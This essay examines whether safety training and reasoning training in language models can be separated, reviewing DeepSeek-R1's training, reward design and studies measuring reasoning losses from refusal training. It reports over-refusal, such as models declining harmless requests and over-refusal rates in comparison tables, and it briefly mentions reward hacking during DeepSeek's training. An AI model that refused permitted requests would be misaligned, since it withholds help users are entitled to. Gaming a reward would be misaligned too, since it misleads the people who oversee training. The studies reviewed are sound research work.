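# Whether safety training and reasoning training can be separated in language models

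## What safety training and reasoning training are, and what separating them would mean

Assistants such as ChatGPT run on large language models, programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Most developers give a model two kinds of extra training before releasing it. Safety training aims to stop the model from giving harmful help, usually by teaching it to refuse some requests or answer them safely. Reasoning training aims to improve multi-step problem solving, especially in mathematics and programming. Both change the same weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that determine what the model writes, and developers sometimes combine the two.

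We usually treat decency and reasoning ability as different qualities in people, since someone can be decent without being good at algebra, or the reverse. The distinction is less obvious in a language model, where one training process may shape both. Developers need to know whether making a model better at solving problems will make it less safe, and how much ability it will lose if they make it safer. A more philosophical question is whether anyone can say what good reasoning is without saying anything about what is worth doing.

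### The stages of training

The reasoning model R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, is a convenient example. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes each stage of its training, and Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that the model has been influential among AI researchers. Newer models have since overtaken it, but the components of its training are still standard.

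Training begins with pretraining, in which the developer adjusts the model's weights so that it predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text as accurately as possible. DeepSeek built R1 from a base model with 671 billion weights, which it pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, including much mathematics and code. Guo and colleagues think this text matters because it leaves the base model able to produce plausible attempts at a solution, and later training can select and strengthen the good ones.

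A base model continues text and does not reliably answer questions or decline them. Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest way to change that. The developer collects example requests with good responses and adjusts the weights so that the model assigns those responses a higher probability. The examples might pair a harmful request with a polite refusal in safety training, or a mathematics problem with a worked solution in reasoning training. In both cases the model learns by imitating the examples, so it also leaves out what they leave out. Guo and colleagues argue that solutions written by people often omit the reflection and checking that a model would benefit from learning.

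Reinforcement learning replaces imitation with trial and reward. The model writes several responses, a scoring system rates them, and the training procedure makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Where no answer is checkably right, the score usually comes from human preferences. It is easier to judge which of two answers is better than to write a good one, as Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, of his course on post-training, points out. So the developer collects comparisons and trains a second model, the reward model, to predict them. The reward model gives each answer y to a prompt x a number r(x, y). The standard formula, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952, converts two such numbers into the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

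P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, A) − r(x, B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

Mathematics and programming allow something more direct. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program compares the final answer with a known solution, or runs the code against a set of tests, and awards 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* describes this as the setting where reinforcement learning can shine, since taste does not enter into it. For each problem DeepSeek sampled 16 responses and gave response i an "advantage", a measure of how it did against the rest of its group:

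A_i = (r_i − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If the reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, and 4 of the 16 responses are correct, then each correct response has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The procedure raises the probability of the correct responses and lowers that of the wrong ones, with limits on how far the model can move in one update. The advantage applies to the whole response, so a muddled step in a correct solution becomes more likely along with the good steps.

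A model's chain of thought is the text it writes before its final answer. DeepSeek's first experiment, R1-Zero, applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without supervised fine-tuning. The prompt asked for reasoning between one pair of markers and an answer between another. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct and the format was right, and no one told the model how to reason. Its chains of thought grew longer during training and began to include checks and second attempts. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American math competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

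R1-Zero was hard to read, however. It sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of thought, and it was weak at ordinary tasks such as writing. For R1 itself DeepSeek therefore used a longer sequence:

1. Supervised fine-tuning on a few thousand long, readable chains of thought.
2. Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, with an added reward for keeping to one language.
3. A second round of supervised fine-tuning, on a mixture of the model's own best solutions and non-reasoning material such as writing tasks.
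4. A second round of reinforcement learning, which aimed at helpfulness, harmlessness and better reasoning together.

The last stage combines safety training and reasoning training. DeepSeek kept the rule-based rewards for mathematics, code and logic, and used two reward models for general requests. It trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of answers that another DeepSeek model had compared, and the safety model on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. The stage lasted 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used the preference-based rewards only in the final 400, because longer exposure led to reward hacking, in which the model scored well without answering well. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that now covers R1, gives another reason for this order, which is that early reasoning skills are fragile and preference rewards become workable only once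 the earlier stages have consolidated them.

This last round raised R1's score on ArenaHard, a benchmark of how well users would like a model's answers, from 75.6 to 92.3. Its score on AIME, a mathematics test, rose only from 78.1 to 79.8, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the large amount of reasoning training the model had already had. Their stage-by-stage comparison shows that user appeal and mathematics can improve at very different rates, but it includes no safety test, so it doesn't show whether harmlessness and reasoning improved together.

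Researchers often work with a shorter version of this sequence. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), for instance, reduces it to reasoning training followed by safety training, so that a model can be measured between the two. But this leaves out the feature of R1's last stage that matters most here: rewards for both goals acted on the same weights in the same run.

### What one score leaves open

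Suppose a human rater prefers a courteous, well-explained refusal to a rude, confused answer that complies. The rater may have approved of the refusal, the argument or the manners, but the label records only which answer the rater chose. Lambert argues more generally that a reward model compresses helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format and length into a single number, and that the developer then optimises hard against that number.

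A large dataset can partly undo the compression, but only if the qualities vary independently. If some refusals are rude and some compliant answers are courteous, a statistical analysis can estimate how much each quality contributes. It can't do so if every refusal is also courteous and well argued, however many labels there are. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a dataset's measurable preferences, which are the features that differ between the paired answers, from its expressed preferences, which are the features that predict which answer won.

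The study examined seven widely used preference datasets. For each one, a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks a complicated signal into a few recurring features, was trained on the differences between paired answers. A language model then described each feature in words, and a regression estimated how much the feature changed an answer's chance of winning, with length held constant. In the data from LMArena, a public site where visitors vote between the answers of two models, refusing the request was associated with a win rate 31 percentage points lower, while headings, lists and bold type were associated with one 19 points higher. By contrast, in HH-RLHF, another of the datasets, answers that engaged with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing had a win rate 14 points lower. Developers commonly mix such datasets, so they may be training models on contradictory preferences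 about refusal without knowing it.

These figures are correlations. Movva and colleagues also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and code, so their results don't show how raters weigh a correct answer against a refusal. Unlike LMArena's data, the preference data in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) showed hardly any difference in refusal between chosen and rejected answers. Tone had a slight effect, and preference seemed to depend on combinations of features. I would not conclude that raters in general do or don't penalize refusals. What can be learned about refusal from preference scores depends on who gave them and which answers they compared.

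A confident tone causes a related problem. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) varied how assertive a model's answers were and found that annotators preferred the more assertive ones. Assertiveness also distorted their ratings of errors, so asking annotators to look for mistakes does not by itself remove the bias. One remedy is to ask for narrower judgments. Whole answers that mix several kinds of fault are hard to compare, so *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) proposes feedback that identifies which part has which problem.

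Verifiable rewards don't depend on a rater's tastes, but they score only the final answer, not the reasoning behind it. *CAPO* (2025) compares two failed solutions to a mathematics problem. One has the right central idea but is off by one in the final calculation, while the other uses an irrelevant method. Both get the same penalty. Likewise, a lucky guess earns the same reward as a careful derivation. A developer who trains on right answers therefore trains good argument only to the extent that good arguments reach right answers more often.

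DeepSeek's design for R1 partly separates these signals. The helpfulness reward model scored only the final summary, to avoid interfering with the underlying reasoning, while the safety reward model scored the whole response, including the chain of thought. This makes the scores more distinct, but it doesn't divide the model, because every reward still changes the same weights.

### Refusal, recognition of harm and the quality of an argument

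Much of the confusion in this area comes from using one word for several things. On the safety side, the differences are easiest to see in a harmless request that looks alarming. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the question "how to kill the lights in my room?", which a model might process as a question about violence or about light switches. Recognition of harm is the model's internal classification of a request as harmful or not. The decision to refuse is whatever in the model determines that it will decline. Refusal is the text in which it declines. Refusing a harmless request, such as this one, is called over-refusal.

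A model may classify a request as harmful and help anyway, or refuse one that it has classified as harmless. Zhao and colleagues found evidence of this in three open chat models with 7 to 8 billion weights. When they pushed the models' internal activity along one direction, the models treated harmless instructions as harmful. Pushing along a different direction mostly produced refusals with no matching change in that classification. Readers of experiments therefore need to check what the experimenters counted, because refusal rates often come from a search for stock phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", which detects the wording of a refusal but not the reason for it.

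Correctness and structure are also separate properties of reasoning. Correctness is whether the final answer is right, and structure is how the steps of the argument depend on, check and revise one another, regardless of their content. The solution in *CAPO* that was off by one had good structure but an incorrect answer, while a lucky guess has a correct answer without good structure.

Faithfulness, by contrast, is whether the written chain of thought accurately describes the process that produced the answer. A chain can be clear, valid and correct and still misdescribe that process. In preparing R1, DeepSeek had human annotators rewrite R1-Zero's reasoning in a natural, conversational style, had a language model rewrite more examples the same way, and used the results in R1's first round of fine-tuning. This is partly why R1 says "I" so often. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that such patterns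 may win unwarranted trust, and say that the vivid style mainly reflects their own engineering. The style is compatible with faithful reasoning but isn't evidence of it.

Persuasiveness is an effect on a reader. An assertive argument may persuade because it is well structured or because its tone hides a gap in its reasoning. A rater who can't independently check an answer will struggle to tell which, so a reward based on that rater's approval will favour both kinds of argument.

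### Four combinations, and a harder one

The table shows how refusing and reasoning can combine in responses to two requests. The first is the question about killing the lights. The second, a training example from *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), is a request for advice on stealing a pair of earbuds from a shop while paying for a packet of gum.

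| | Reasons well | Reasons badly |
|---|---|---|
| **Refuses** | Earbuds: the model works out that the plan is theft, declines, explains why and suggests saving up for a pair. | Lights: the model reacts to the word "kill" and declines. |
| **Complies** | Lights: the model works out that "kill" means "switch off" and explains how to do it. | Earbuds: the model argues that anyone who pays for gum is a paying customer, so nothing counts as stolen, and gives the advice. |

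A model can refuse a request or comply with it, and can reason well or badly in either case, so refusing is not the same as reasoning well. Teaching a model to refuse more often could produce badly reasoned refusals as easily as well-reasoned ones.

But the table does not show that *safety* is independent of reasoning, because the model does what we would want only in the two cells on the left. If these four cases were the only ones, better reasoning would be the way to get safer behaviour.

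The table leaves out some pairings of request and response. A model might refuse the earbuds request because it has a crude rule against the word "bag". The reasoning is bad and the outcome is safe only by luck, since a rephrased request would get past the rule. The opposite case is harder to accept. A model might take the theft as its task and plan it carefully, listing what could go wrong, checking each step against the others, and correcting a mistake it finds. Every inference holds, and the result is a well-structured argument for a harmful end.

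One could say that the model reasoned well but pursued a bad goal. On that view, reasoning concerns the choice of means, and the rubric for grading it need not mention the goal. One could also say that the model reasoned badly, because its reasoning never addressed whether it should help with a theft, as good deliberation would have. I don't think an experiment can decide between these descriptions, because they use different standards of reasoning. The choice between them determines whether perfect reasoning training would leave a model's aims unchanged. The issue is easy to miss in mathematics, where someone else has already set the goal and a correct answer rarely harms anyone.

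### Safe completions: safety without a refusal boundary

OpenAI changed its training method because the gap between refusing and being safe had practical consequences. Until 2025 it had mainly taught its models a refusal boundary, which separates requests they should answer in full from those they should decline. Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI show how this can fail in o3, a reasoning model trained this way. They asked it for the same electrical specifications for igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance, in two wordings. o3 fully answered the version that read like a technical exercise but flatly refused the slightly blunter one. The information would have been equally useful to someone with bad intentions in both cases, but o3 had been trained to focus on the apparent purpose of the question.

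Their alternative, safe completion, trains on the safety of the answer. It builds on deliberative alignment, OpenAI's earlier method of teaching models to reason about written safety policies before they reply. During supervised fine-tuning the model learns three kinds of response: a direct answer when the request is harmless, a general answer without operational detail when full detail would be risky, and a refusal with constructive alternatives when no part of the request is safe to fulfil. During reinforcement learning, two reward models score each final response from 0 to 1, one for helpfulness (h) and one for safety (s). The reward is their product:

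reward = h × s

Because the helpfulness score h is multiplied by the safety score s, an answer with s = 0 gets no reward, however helpful it is. If the scores were added, a more helpful answer could make up for being unsafe. To use invented numbers, a detailed and dangerous answer with h = 0.9 and s = 0 gets a reward of 0, while a bare refusal with h = 0.1 and s = 1 gets 0.1. A refusal that gives reasons and suggests a lawful alternative might have h = 0.6 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.6. The helpfulness score counts indirect as well as direct help, so training also rewards the model for doing more than apologising.

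OpenAI rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour to match. The test used to be whether a user was seeking instructions for wrongdoing, and is now whether the response would materially lower the barrier to harmful action. The new policy allows a broad overview of how car thieves work, but not step-by-step guidance. The user's purpose still matters, however. If someone announces a plan to blow up a building, the model should refuse to answer even a question that would otherwise be fine.

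Yuan and colleagues tested the method on two pairs of models. In the controlled pair, which resembled OpenAI's o4-mini, they varied only the type of safety training and kept the architecture, the amount of safety training and the other data the same. The production pair was o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which also differ in many other ways. The test set had about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use, and a reasoning model graded four responses to each.

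In the controlled pair, safe completion improved safety on dual-use prompts, which have both legitimate and harmful uses. Safety stayed about the same on clearly benign and clearly malicious prompts, except for a small decline on malicious requests about illegal activity. Among safe responses to malicious prompts, helpfulness rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. In the production pair, GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. Its unsafe answers were also less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, the graders rated 14.7% of its unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

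OpenAI was grading its own method, and part of the helpfulness gain follows from how it defined helpfulness. Its scale gives hard refusals the lowest mark and gives credit for safety advice and alternatives, which the new reward encourages. The human evaluation is more convincing on helpfulness. Reviewers compared responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour without seeing OpenAI's policy or knowing which model wrote each response. In the controlled pair, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%, with the rest ties.

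So a model can stop making many flat refusals without becoming less safe, at least as these graders and reviewers judged it. Refusal rate is therefore a poor measure of safety, because a model that refuses less after a change in training may have become more dangerous or better at giving safe answers. Yuan and colleagues did not test mathematics or any similar skill, so their comparison does not show whether safe completion also reduces reasoning ability less than refusal training does.

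### Four senses of "separate"

People who disagree about whether safety and reasoning are separable may be making claims of different kinds, which call for different evidence.

Two properties are separable in behaviour if one can occur without the other. One clear case is enough to show that this is possible, and the keyword refusal shows it for refusal and good reasoning. To find out how often it happens, researchers have to score the same responses for both properties, using a safety measure that does more than count refusals. Comparing scores across many models is weaker evidence than it looks, because a well-funded developer may invest in both properties, and the two scores would then rise together even if the properties were otherwise unrelated.

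Safety and reasoning are separable in training if a developer can improve one without changing the other. To test this, experimenters can take copies of one model, give one copy safety training and another the same amount of training on unrelated material, and then test both for reasoning. They then repeat the experiment with reasoning training and a test of safety. The copy trained on unrelated material is important because almost any further training can make a model forget things, and without that copy, ordinary forgetting could be mistaken for a specific conflict between safety and reasoning. Huang and colleagues measured a loss of reasoning accuracy after safety training, but this is evidence about particular data and a particular procedure. Showing that the two are inseparable in training would require finding such a loss across many different training recipes, including those designed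 to avoid it.

Safety and reasoning are separable in mechanism if they depend on different internal parts of the model, such as different directions in its activation space. Finding patterns that correlate with each behaviour is some evidence of this, but intervention gives stronger evidence. Changing one part should alter safety without affecting reasoning, and changing another should alter reasoning without affecting safety. Zhao and colleagues ran experiments of roughly this form, but they separated recognition of harm from refusal. Both belong to safety, so the result leaves open whether either is separate from the mechanisms the model uses to solve problems.

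Safety and reasoning are separable in definition if one can be specified without mentioning the other, or any values at all. Experiments cannot settle whether they are. A reasonable test is whether two people with opposed values could apply the same rubric and reach the same score. DeepSeek's reward for mathematics passes easily, since it only compares an answer with a reference. A rubric for good deliberation about what to do might not. Safety could also depend on reasoning without the reverse being true. Under OpenAI's policy, judging whether a response would materially lower the barrier to harm requires reasoning about consequences, while checking a sum requires no view about harm.

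Safety training and reasoning training can be separable in one sense but not in another. R1 used separate rewards for mathematics and harmlessness, but both trained the same weights. Two abilities might also rely on different parts of a model and still interfere with each other during training, because an update meant for one can disrupt weights the other depends on. Conversely, a developer who mixes reasoning problems into safety training might keep safety and reasoning scores steady even if the same parts of the model serve both abilities.

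## What safety training costs in reasoning ability

Separability in training is the easiest of the four senses of "separate" to test, because anyone with an open model can add safety training and measure how its performance in mathematics changes. Huang and colleagues did this in March 2025 and called the loss they found the "safety tax". Their experiment is small and has a serious confound, but most later work on the question starts from it.

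### The Safety Tax experiment

The main model was s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion weights. Its developers made it by fine-tuning an ordinary chat model, Qwen-32B-instruct, on problems with long worked solutions. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of s1.1-32B, each on 1,000 harmful questions for five epochs (passes through the data), updating all the weights. Each run took 10 to 15 minutes on eight GPUs.

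One copy was trained on DirectRefusal, a dataset that Huang and colleagues assembled, in which every harmful question is followed by the same one-line chain of thought, "I should not answer this question!", and then a refusal. The other was trained on SafeChain, another team's dataset, whose chains of thought are long and vary with the question. When someone asks for classified details of FBI investigations, for example, the chain of thought covers the person's possible motives, the relevant law and the potential harm before the refusal.

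Three benchmarks measured reasoning: AIME24 (30 competition problems), GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and MATH500 (500 mathematics problems). For safety, a moderation model judged the answers to 1,000 new harmful questions, and the harmful score is the percentage of answers it judged harmful.

| | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.70 |
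| After reasoning training | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.40 |
| Then DirectRefusal | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.80 |
| Then SafeChain | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.80 |

Reasoning training had made the model much better at mathematics but also much more willing to give harmful answers. Safety training with DirectRefusal almost eliminated the harmful answers but lowered average accuracy by 30.9 points. Training with SafeChain halved the rate of harmful answers and lowered accuracy by 7.1 points.

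The loss from SafeChain is less certain than the loss from DirectRefusal. On AIME24, the SafeChain copy solved 9 of the 30 problems and the original solved 12. A score of 40% on 30 problems has a standard error of about nine percentage points, so a difference of three problems could easily be luck. Because the average weights the benchmarks equally, those three problems account for nearly half of SafeChain's measured loss. The loss from DirectRefusal is far too large to be luck, since correct answers on MATH500 fell from 458 to 244.

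Training on DirectRefusal also left the model worse at all three benchmarks than the chat model it was built from. If this training had only undone the reasoning training, the model's score would have returned to about 41%, but it fell to 32%. The thousand refusals contain no mathematics, so the model must have learned something more general about how to respond.

Huang and colleagues repeated the test on two other 32-billion-weight reasoning models, using only GPQA to measure reasoning. Both models lost about 15 points with DirectRefusal. With SafeChain, LIMO, the weaker of the two, lost 8 points and its harmful score rose from 29.5 to 30.5. This is hard to describe as a trade-off between safety and reasoning, because LIMO became no safer. The other model, which DeepSeek had trained on R1's output, lost only 1 point with SafeChain, and its harmful score fell from 50.7 to 42.1. Huang and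 colleagues suggest that the loss was small because a DeepSeek model had also generated SafeChain's chains of thought, so the text already resembled this model's own output.

Huang and colleagues did not measure over-refusal, so the DirectRefusal copy's harmful score of 0.8 could reflect good judgement about harm or a readiness to refuse almost anything that looks improper. One of the "harmful" questions they print asks what the f-word is in Spanish, and the copy gets credit for declining to answer.

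### Refusing and thinking briefly

A model that imitates DirectRefusal learns both to refuse and to think for only one line before answering. Reasoning models are good at mathematics because they use long chains of thought, so a habit of brief thinking could greatly lower a model's mathematics scores even if learning to refuse had no effect on them.

A control could separate the effect of brief thinking from that of refusals by fine-tuning another copy of the model on 1,000 harmless questions, each with a fixed one-line thought such as "I can answer this directly" and a short correct answer. If accuracy fell about as far as it did with DirectRefusal, brief thinking would explain the loss. If accuracy stayed near 63%, the refusals would explain it. Huang and colleagues did not run this control. They also do not report how long the retrained models' chains of thought were on the mathematics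 problems or whether the models refused any of them, either of which would have helped to explain the drop. Training a further copy on harmless questions with long chains of thought would have measured ordinary forgetting.

Comparing DirectRefusal with SafeChain is a poor way to test whether brief thinking causes the loss in reasoning ability. The model trained on SafeChain, which has longer thoughts, lost less, as expected if brief thinking is the cause. But it also refused much less, so if safety itself reduces reasoning ability, the model could have lost less because it gained less safety.

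In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on a mixture of refusals and ordinary answers, all with full chains of thought, then repeated the training with the chains of thought removed from the refusals only. Removing them lowered average accuracy on four benchmarks from 67.6% to 64.1% for an 8-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek's R1-Distill series (smaller open models trained on R1's output), and from 44.0% to 42.0% for the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. Training on refusals without chains of thought therefore seems to damage reasoning, even when the ordinary answers still include them. It also made the 8-billion-parameter model less safe. Lee and colleagues suspect that switching between thinking and not thinking destabilises a model's behaviour, but they did not test that explanation.

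These losses are still far smaller than 31 points. The difference may be partly because DirectRefusal had no harmless examples to counteract the habit. The size of the change to the weights may also contribute.

### The same model, taught differently

Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *STAR-1*, also fine-tuned all the weights of reasoning models for five epochs on 1,000 harmful questions, but they chose the examples differently. They began with 41,000 harmful requests from 18 sources, sorted them into eight categories and wrote a safety policy for each category. They then gave DeepSeek-R1 each request with the relevant policy to reason about. OpenAI's GPT-4o graded the results for safety, relevance of the policy and soundness of the reasoning, and only 2,368 examples got full marks on all three. Wang and colleagues cut these to 1,000, keeping a balance of categories and sources.

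One of the five models Wang and colleagues trained on STAR-1 was the 32-billion-weight R1-Distill model that Huang and colleagues had tested. Training on DirectRefusal had lowered its GPQA score from 55.6% to 40.4%. After training on STAR-1, the score rose from 56.6% to 61.6%, and the share of safe answers on four safety benchmarks rose from 68.4% to 96.1%. Both studies used the same number of examples and epochs, so training on a thousand refusal examples doesn't inevitably lower the score by 15 points. But Wang and colleagues also used one-fifth the learning rate (the setting that controls how far each update moves the weights), so we can't tell from this comparison which difference mattered.

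Across their five models, which ranged from 1.5 to 32 billion weights, the average safety rate rose by 40 points and average reasoning accuracy fell by 1.1. Changes in accuracy for individual models ranged from a loss of 3.0 points to a gain of 1.3. Other groups have found larger losses. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a somewhat different set of benchmarks and measured losses of 2.5, 4.0 and 4.7 points after STAR-1 training on R1-Distill models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion weights. A loss of a few points is probably a fairer estimate for these models than a loss of one point.

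Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA Is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, did the opposite. They kept DirectRefusal, one-line thoughts included, and restricted the update. Full fine-tuning can change every number in a weight matrix W. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds:

W′ = W + (α / r) · BA

The rank r limits how many independent directions the change can have, and α sets its scale. In a 5,000 by 5,000 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts 25 million numbers, while LoRA with r = 1 adjusts 10,000. Earlier research had linked refusal to very few directions inside a model, but Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that full fine-tuning on DirectRefusal spread its changes over roughly 40 to 100 directions in most layers. They conjectured that the unnecessary directions were damaging reasoning.

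Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested this on the R1-Distill models with 7 and 14 billion weights, using AIME, GPQA and two programming benchmarks. Full fine-tuning made the models safe but less accurate, as in the original experiment. With rank-1 LoRA, the best versions of the 7-billion-weight model beat the original model on every reasoning task, and their safety score was about 0.03 lower than after full fine-tuning, on a scale from 0 to 1. The larger model lost a little accuracy and became about as safe as full fine-tuning made it. These results are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers saved a version after each of ten epochs and could see how each one scored when picking the best. They also tried higher ranks on the larger model, where accuracy generally fell as the rank rose.

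The one-line thoughts were still in the data, so they can't have caused the large original loss in reasoning ability by themselves. Perhaps a small update teaches the model to think briefly only about harmful questions, while a large one makes it think briefly about mathematics too.

### Five methods side by side

Lee and colleagues compared several of these methods under more uniform conditions, using LoRA for all of them. They included their own method, ThinkSafe, and SAFEPATH, which trains a model only to begin its chain of thought with "Let's think about safety first". The table gives their results, in percentages, for two models with 8 billion weights each. "Harmful" is the average rate of harmful answers on three benchmarks. Lower is better for both "Harmful" and over-refusal.

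| | R1-Distill-8B: harmful | Over-refusal | Reasoning | Qwen3-8B: harmful | Over-refusal | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.0 | 0.4 | 67.7 | 26.0 | 0.4 | 76.1 |
| DirectRefusal | 21.9 | 50.0 | 62.9 | 18.1 | 37.6 | 78.0 |
| SafeChain | 44.4 | 1.6 | 64.1 | 38.9 | 1.2 | 78.7 |
| STAR-1 | 14.1 | 12.0 | 64.5 | 18.3 | 6.8 | 78.6 |
| SAFEPATH | 49.7 | 0.4 | 66.4 | 27.1 | 1.2 | 78.6 |
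| ThinkSafe | 24.9 | 1.6 | 67.6 | 5.6 | 1.2 | 78.4 |

In Lee and colleagues' tests, SAFEPATH preserves reasoning but barely changes the rate of harmful answers. A method can avoid the safety tax simply by changing the model very little, so a reasoning score is only informative alongside a safety score. Lee and colleagues were testing a rival method, and SAFEPATH's inventors might get better results with other settings.

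Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose by about two points with every method, but this isn't a benefit of safety, because it also happened with SafeChain, which made the model considerably more harmful. The GPQA score rose by 7 to 11 points in all five cases, so the original model may have had some problem with that benchmark, perhaps in how it set out or finished its answers, that almost any further training would fix.

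### Training on the model's own reasoning

ThinkSafe is based on a guess about why safety training damages reasoning: the examples usually come from another model, so the student has to learn that model's way of thinking along with the refusals. Lee and colleagues therefore have the student write its own examples. Before each harmful question, they add an instruction telling the student that the question is harmful and that it should refuse. The student then writes a refusal with its own chain of thought. It also answers harmless questions as usual. A separate safety model, Llama-Guard-3, filters out unsafe responses, and the student trains on the rest with the added instruction removed.

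A short piece of mathematics supports the idea. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero when they are the same. Let p be the model's own distribution over responses to a prompt, and let a safety filter accept a fraction α of them. Call what remains after filtering p⁺. For any other distribution r that contains only acceptable responses, such as a teacher's,

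KL(r ‖ p) = −ln α + KL(r ‖ p⁺)

The first term is the minimum distance the model must move to satisfy the filter. If half the model's responses pass, it is about 0.69, regardless of who writes the examples. The second term is the extra distance from using someone else's responses, and it is zero only when r is the model's own filtered distribution. On harmless prompts the filter accepts nearly everything, so fitting self-written examples requires almost no change. If the filter accepts 99% of the model's solutions to a mathematics problem, filtering can change their expected accuracy by at most one percentage point.

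Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this result describes the training examples, not the trained model. The instruction to refuse also shifts the student away from its natural distribution on harmful questions. But the instruction can't simply be dropped. When Lee and colleagues generated Qwen3-8B's responses without it and kept only the questions for which all five responses were safe, training on those responses did not make the model safer, because most of the questions were ones it already handled well.

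ThinkSafe changed average reasoning accuracy by between −1.0 and +3.5 points across seven models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, and it improved safety in all of them. However, Llama-Guard-3 both selected the training examples and judged harmfulness in the tests, so some of the safety gain may come from fitting the models to its judgments.

The most striking evidence for the foreign-text explanation is that Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning accuracy dropped by 22.6 points when Lee and colleagues trained it on examples that R1-Distill-1.5B had written by the same method. The two models are about the same size and both think at length. The drop was comparable to the one DirectRefusal caused in the original experiment, even though these examples contained no one-line thoughts. However, R1-Distill-1.5B is a weaker reasoner, so some of the drop may have come from training on worse thinking, not just unfamiliar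 thinking.

Unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation. Lee and colleagues measured how surprising each dataset was to the student using perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among at each step. For Qwen3-1.7B, perplexity was 1.55 on ThinkSafe's examples and 7.35 on STAR-1's. Yet training on STAR-1 barely changed that model's reasoning accuracy, which was 64.9% before and 65.0% after. Good examples can evidently be unfamiliar to the student without harming its reasoning, at least when the update is small.

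### Rewards in place of examples

Reinforcement learning also keeps the training text close to the model's own, because the model writes the responses. *Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on the R1-Distill model with 7 billion weights, using STAR-1's prompts for both. Supervised fine-tuning made the model safer and left its AIME24 score about the same, but noticeably lowered its GPQA accuracy. Reinforcement learning improved both safety and the AIME24 score.

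Jia and colleagues also found that supervised fine-tuning transfers poorly between model families. STAR-1 raised the average safety score of the R1-Distill model by 0.39, on a scale from 0 to 1, but that of IBM's Granite-4.0-Tiny-Preview by only 0.02. Granite started out safer, so it had less room to improve, but it still finished below the R1-Distill model. Jia and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that DeepSeek-R1 wrote STAR-1's reasoning. Huang and colleagues gave the same explanation for why SafeChain did little harm to a DeepSeek model's reasoning ability.

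Results from other groups are mixed. Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method behind R1, and rewarded safety and correct formatting but not correct answers. Reasoning accuracy went from 45.0% to 45.7%, while a combined rate of harmful answers and over-refusals fell from 48.2% to 37.0%. ThinkSafe reached 44.0% accuracy and a combined rate of 29.7% in about a seventh of the time. But when Sun and colleagues used GRPO with a single reward for safe responses, the 7-billion-parameter R1-Distill model lost 3.8 points of general ability. So letting a model write its own training text does not guarantee that it will keep its reasoning ability.

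Sun and colleagues' own method, SAVeR², adds two protections for reasoning ability. It mixes mathematics, programming and other reasoning problems into the safety training, with rewards for correct answers, and it removes the part of each safety update that conflicts with the reasoning update. On the same 7-billion-weight model, average safety rose from 44.0 to 92.8, while general ability fell from 65.5 to 64.8. With 14 billion weights, general ability rose from 73.4 to 73.8. Performance on some tests fell more than the average. On LiveCodeBench, a set of 166 programming problems, the 7-billion-weight model solved 66 before training and 56 after.

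Mixing in reasoning problems also changes what the comparison measures, because practice in mathematics can make up for ability lost in learning to refuse. Isolating the effect of the safety part would require comparing SAVeR² with the same reinforcement learning on reasoning problems alone. Sun and colleagues use that baseline in their theory to define how much a single update harms reasoning, but they measure their trained models against the original model. Their results show that a developer can end up with a safer model that reasons about as well as before, which is what matters in practice, but they don't rule out that the safety training itself reduced reasoning ability.

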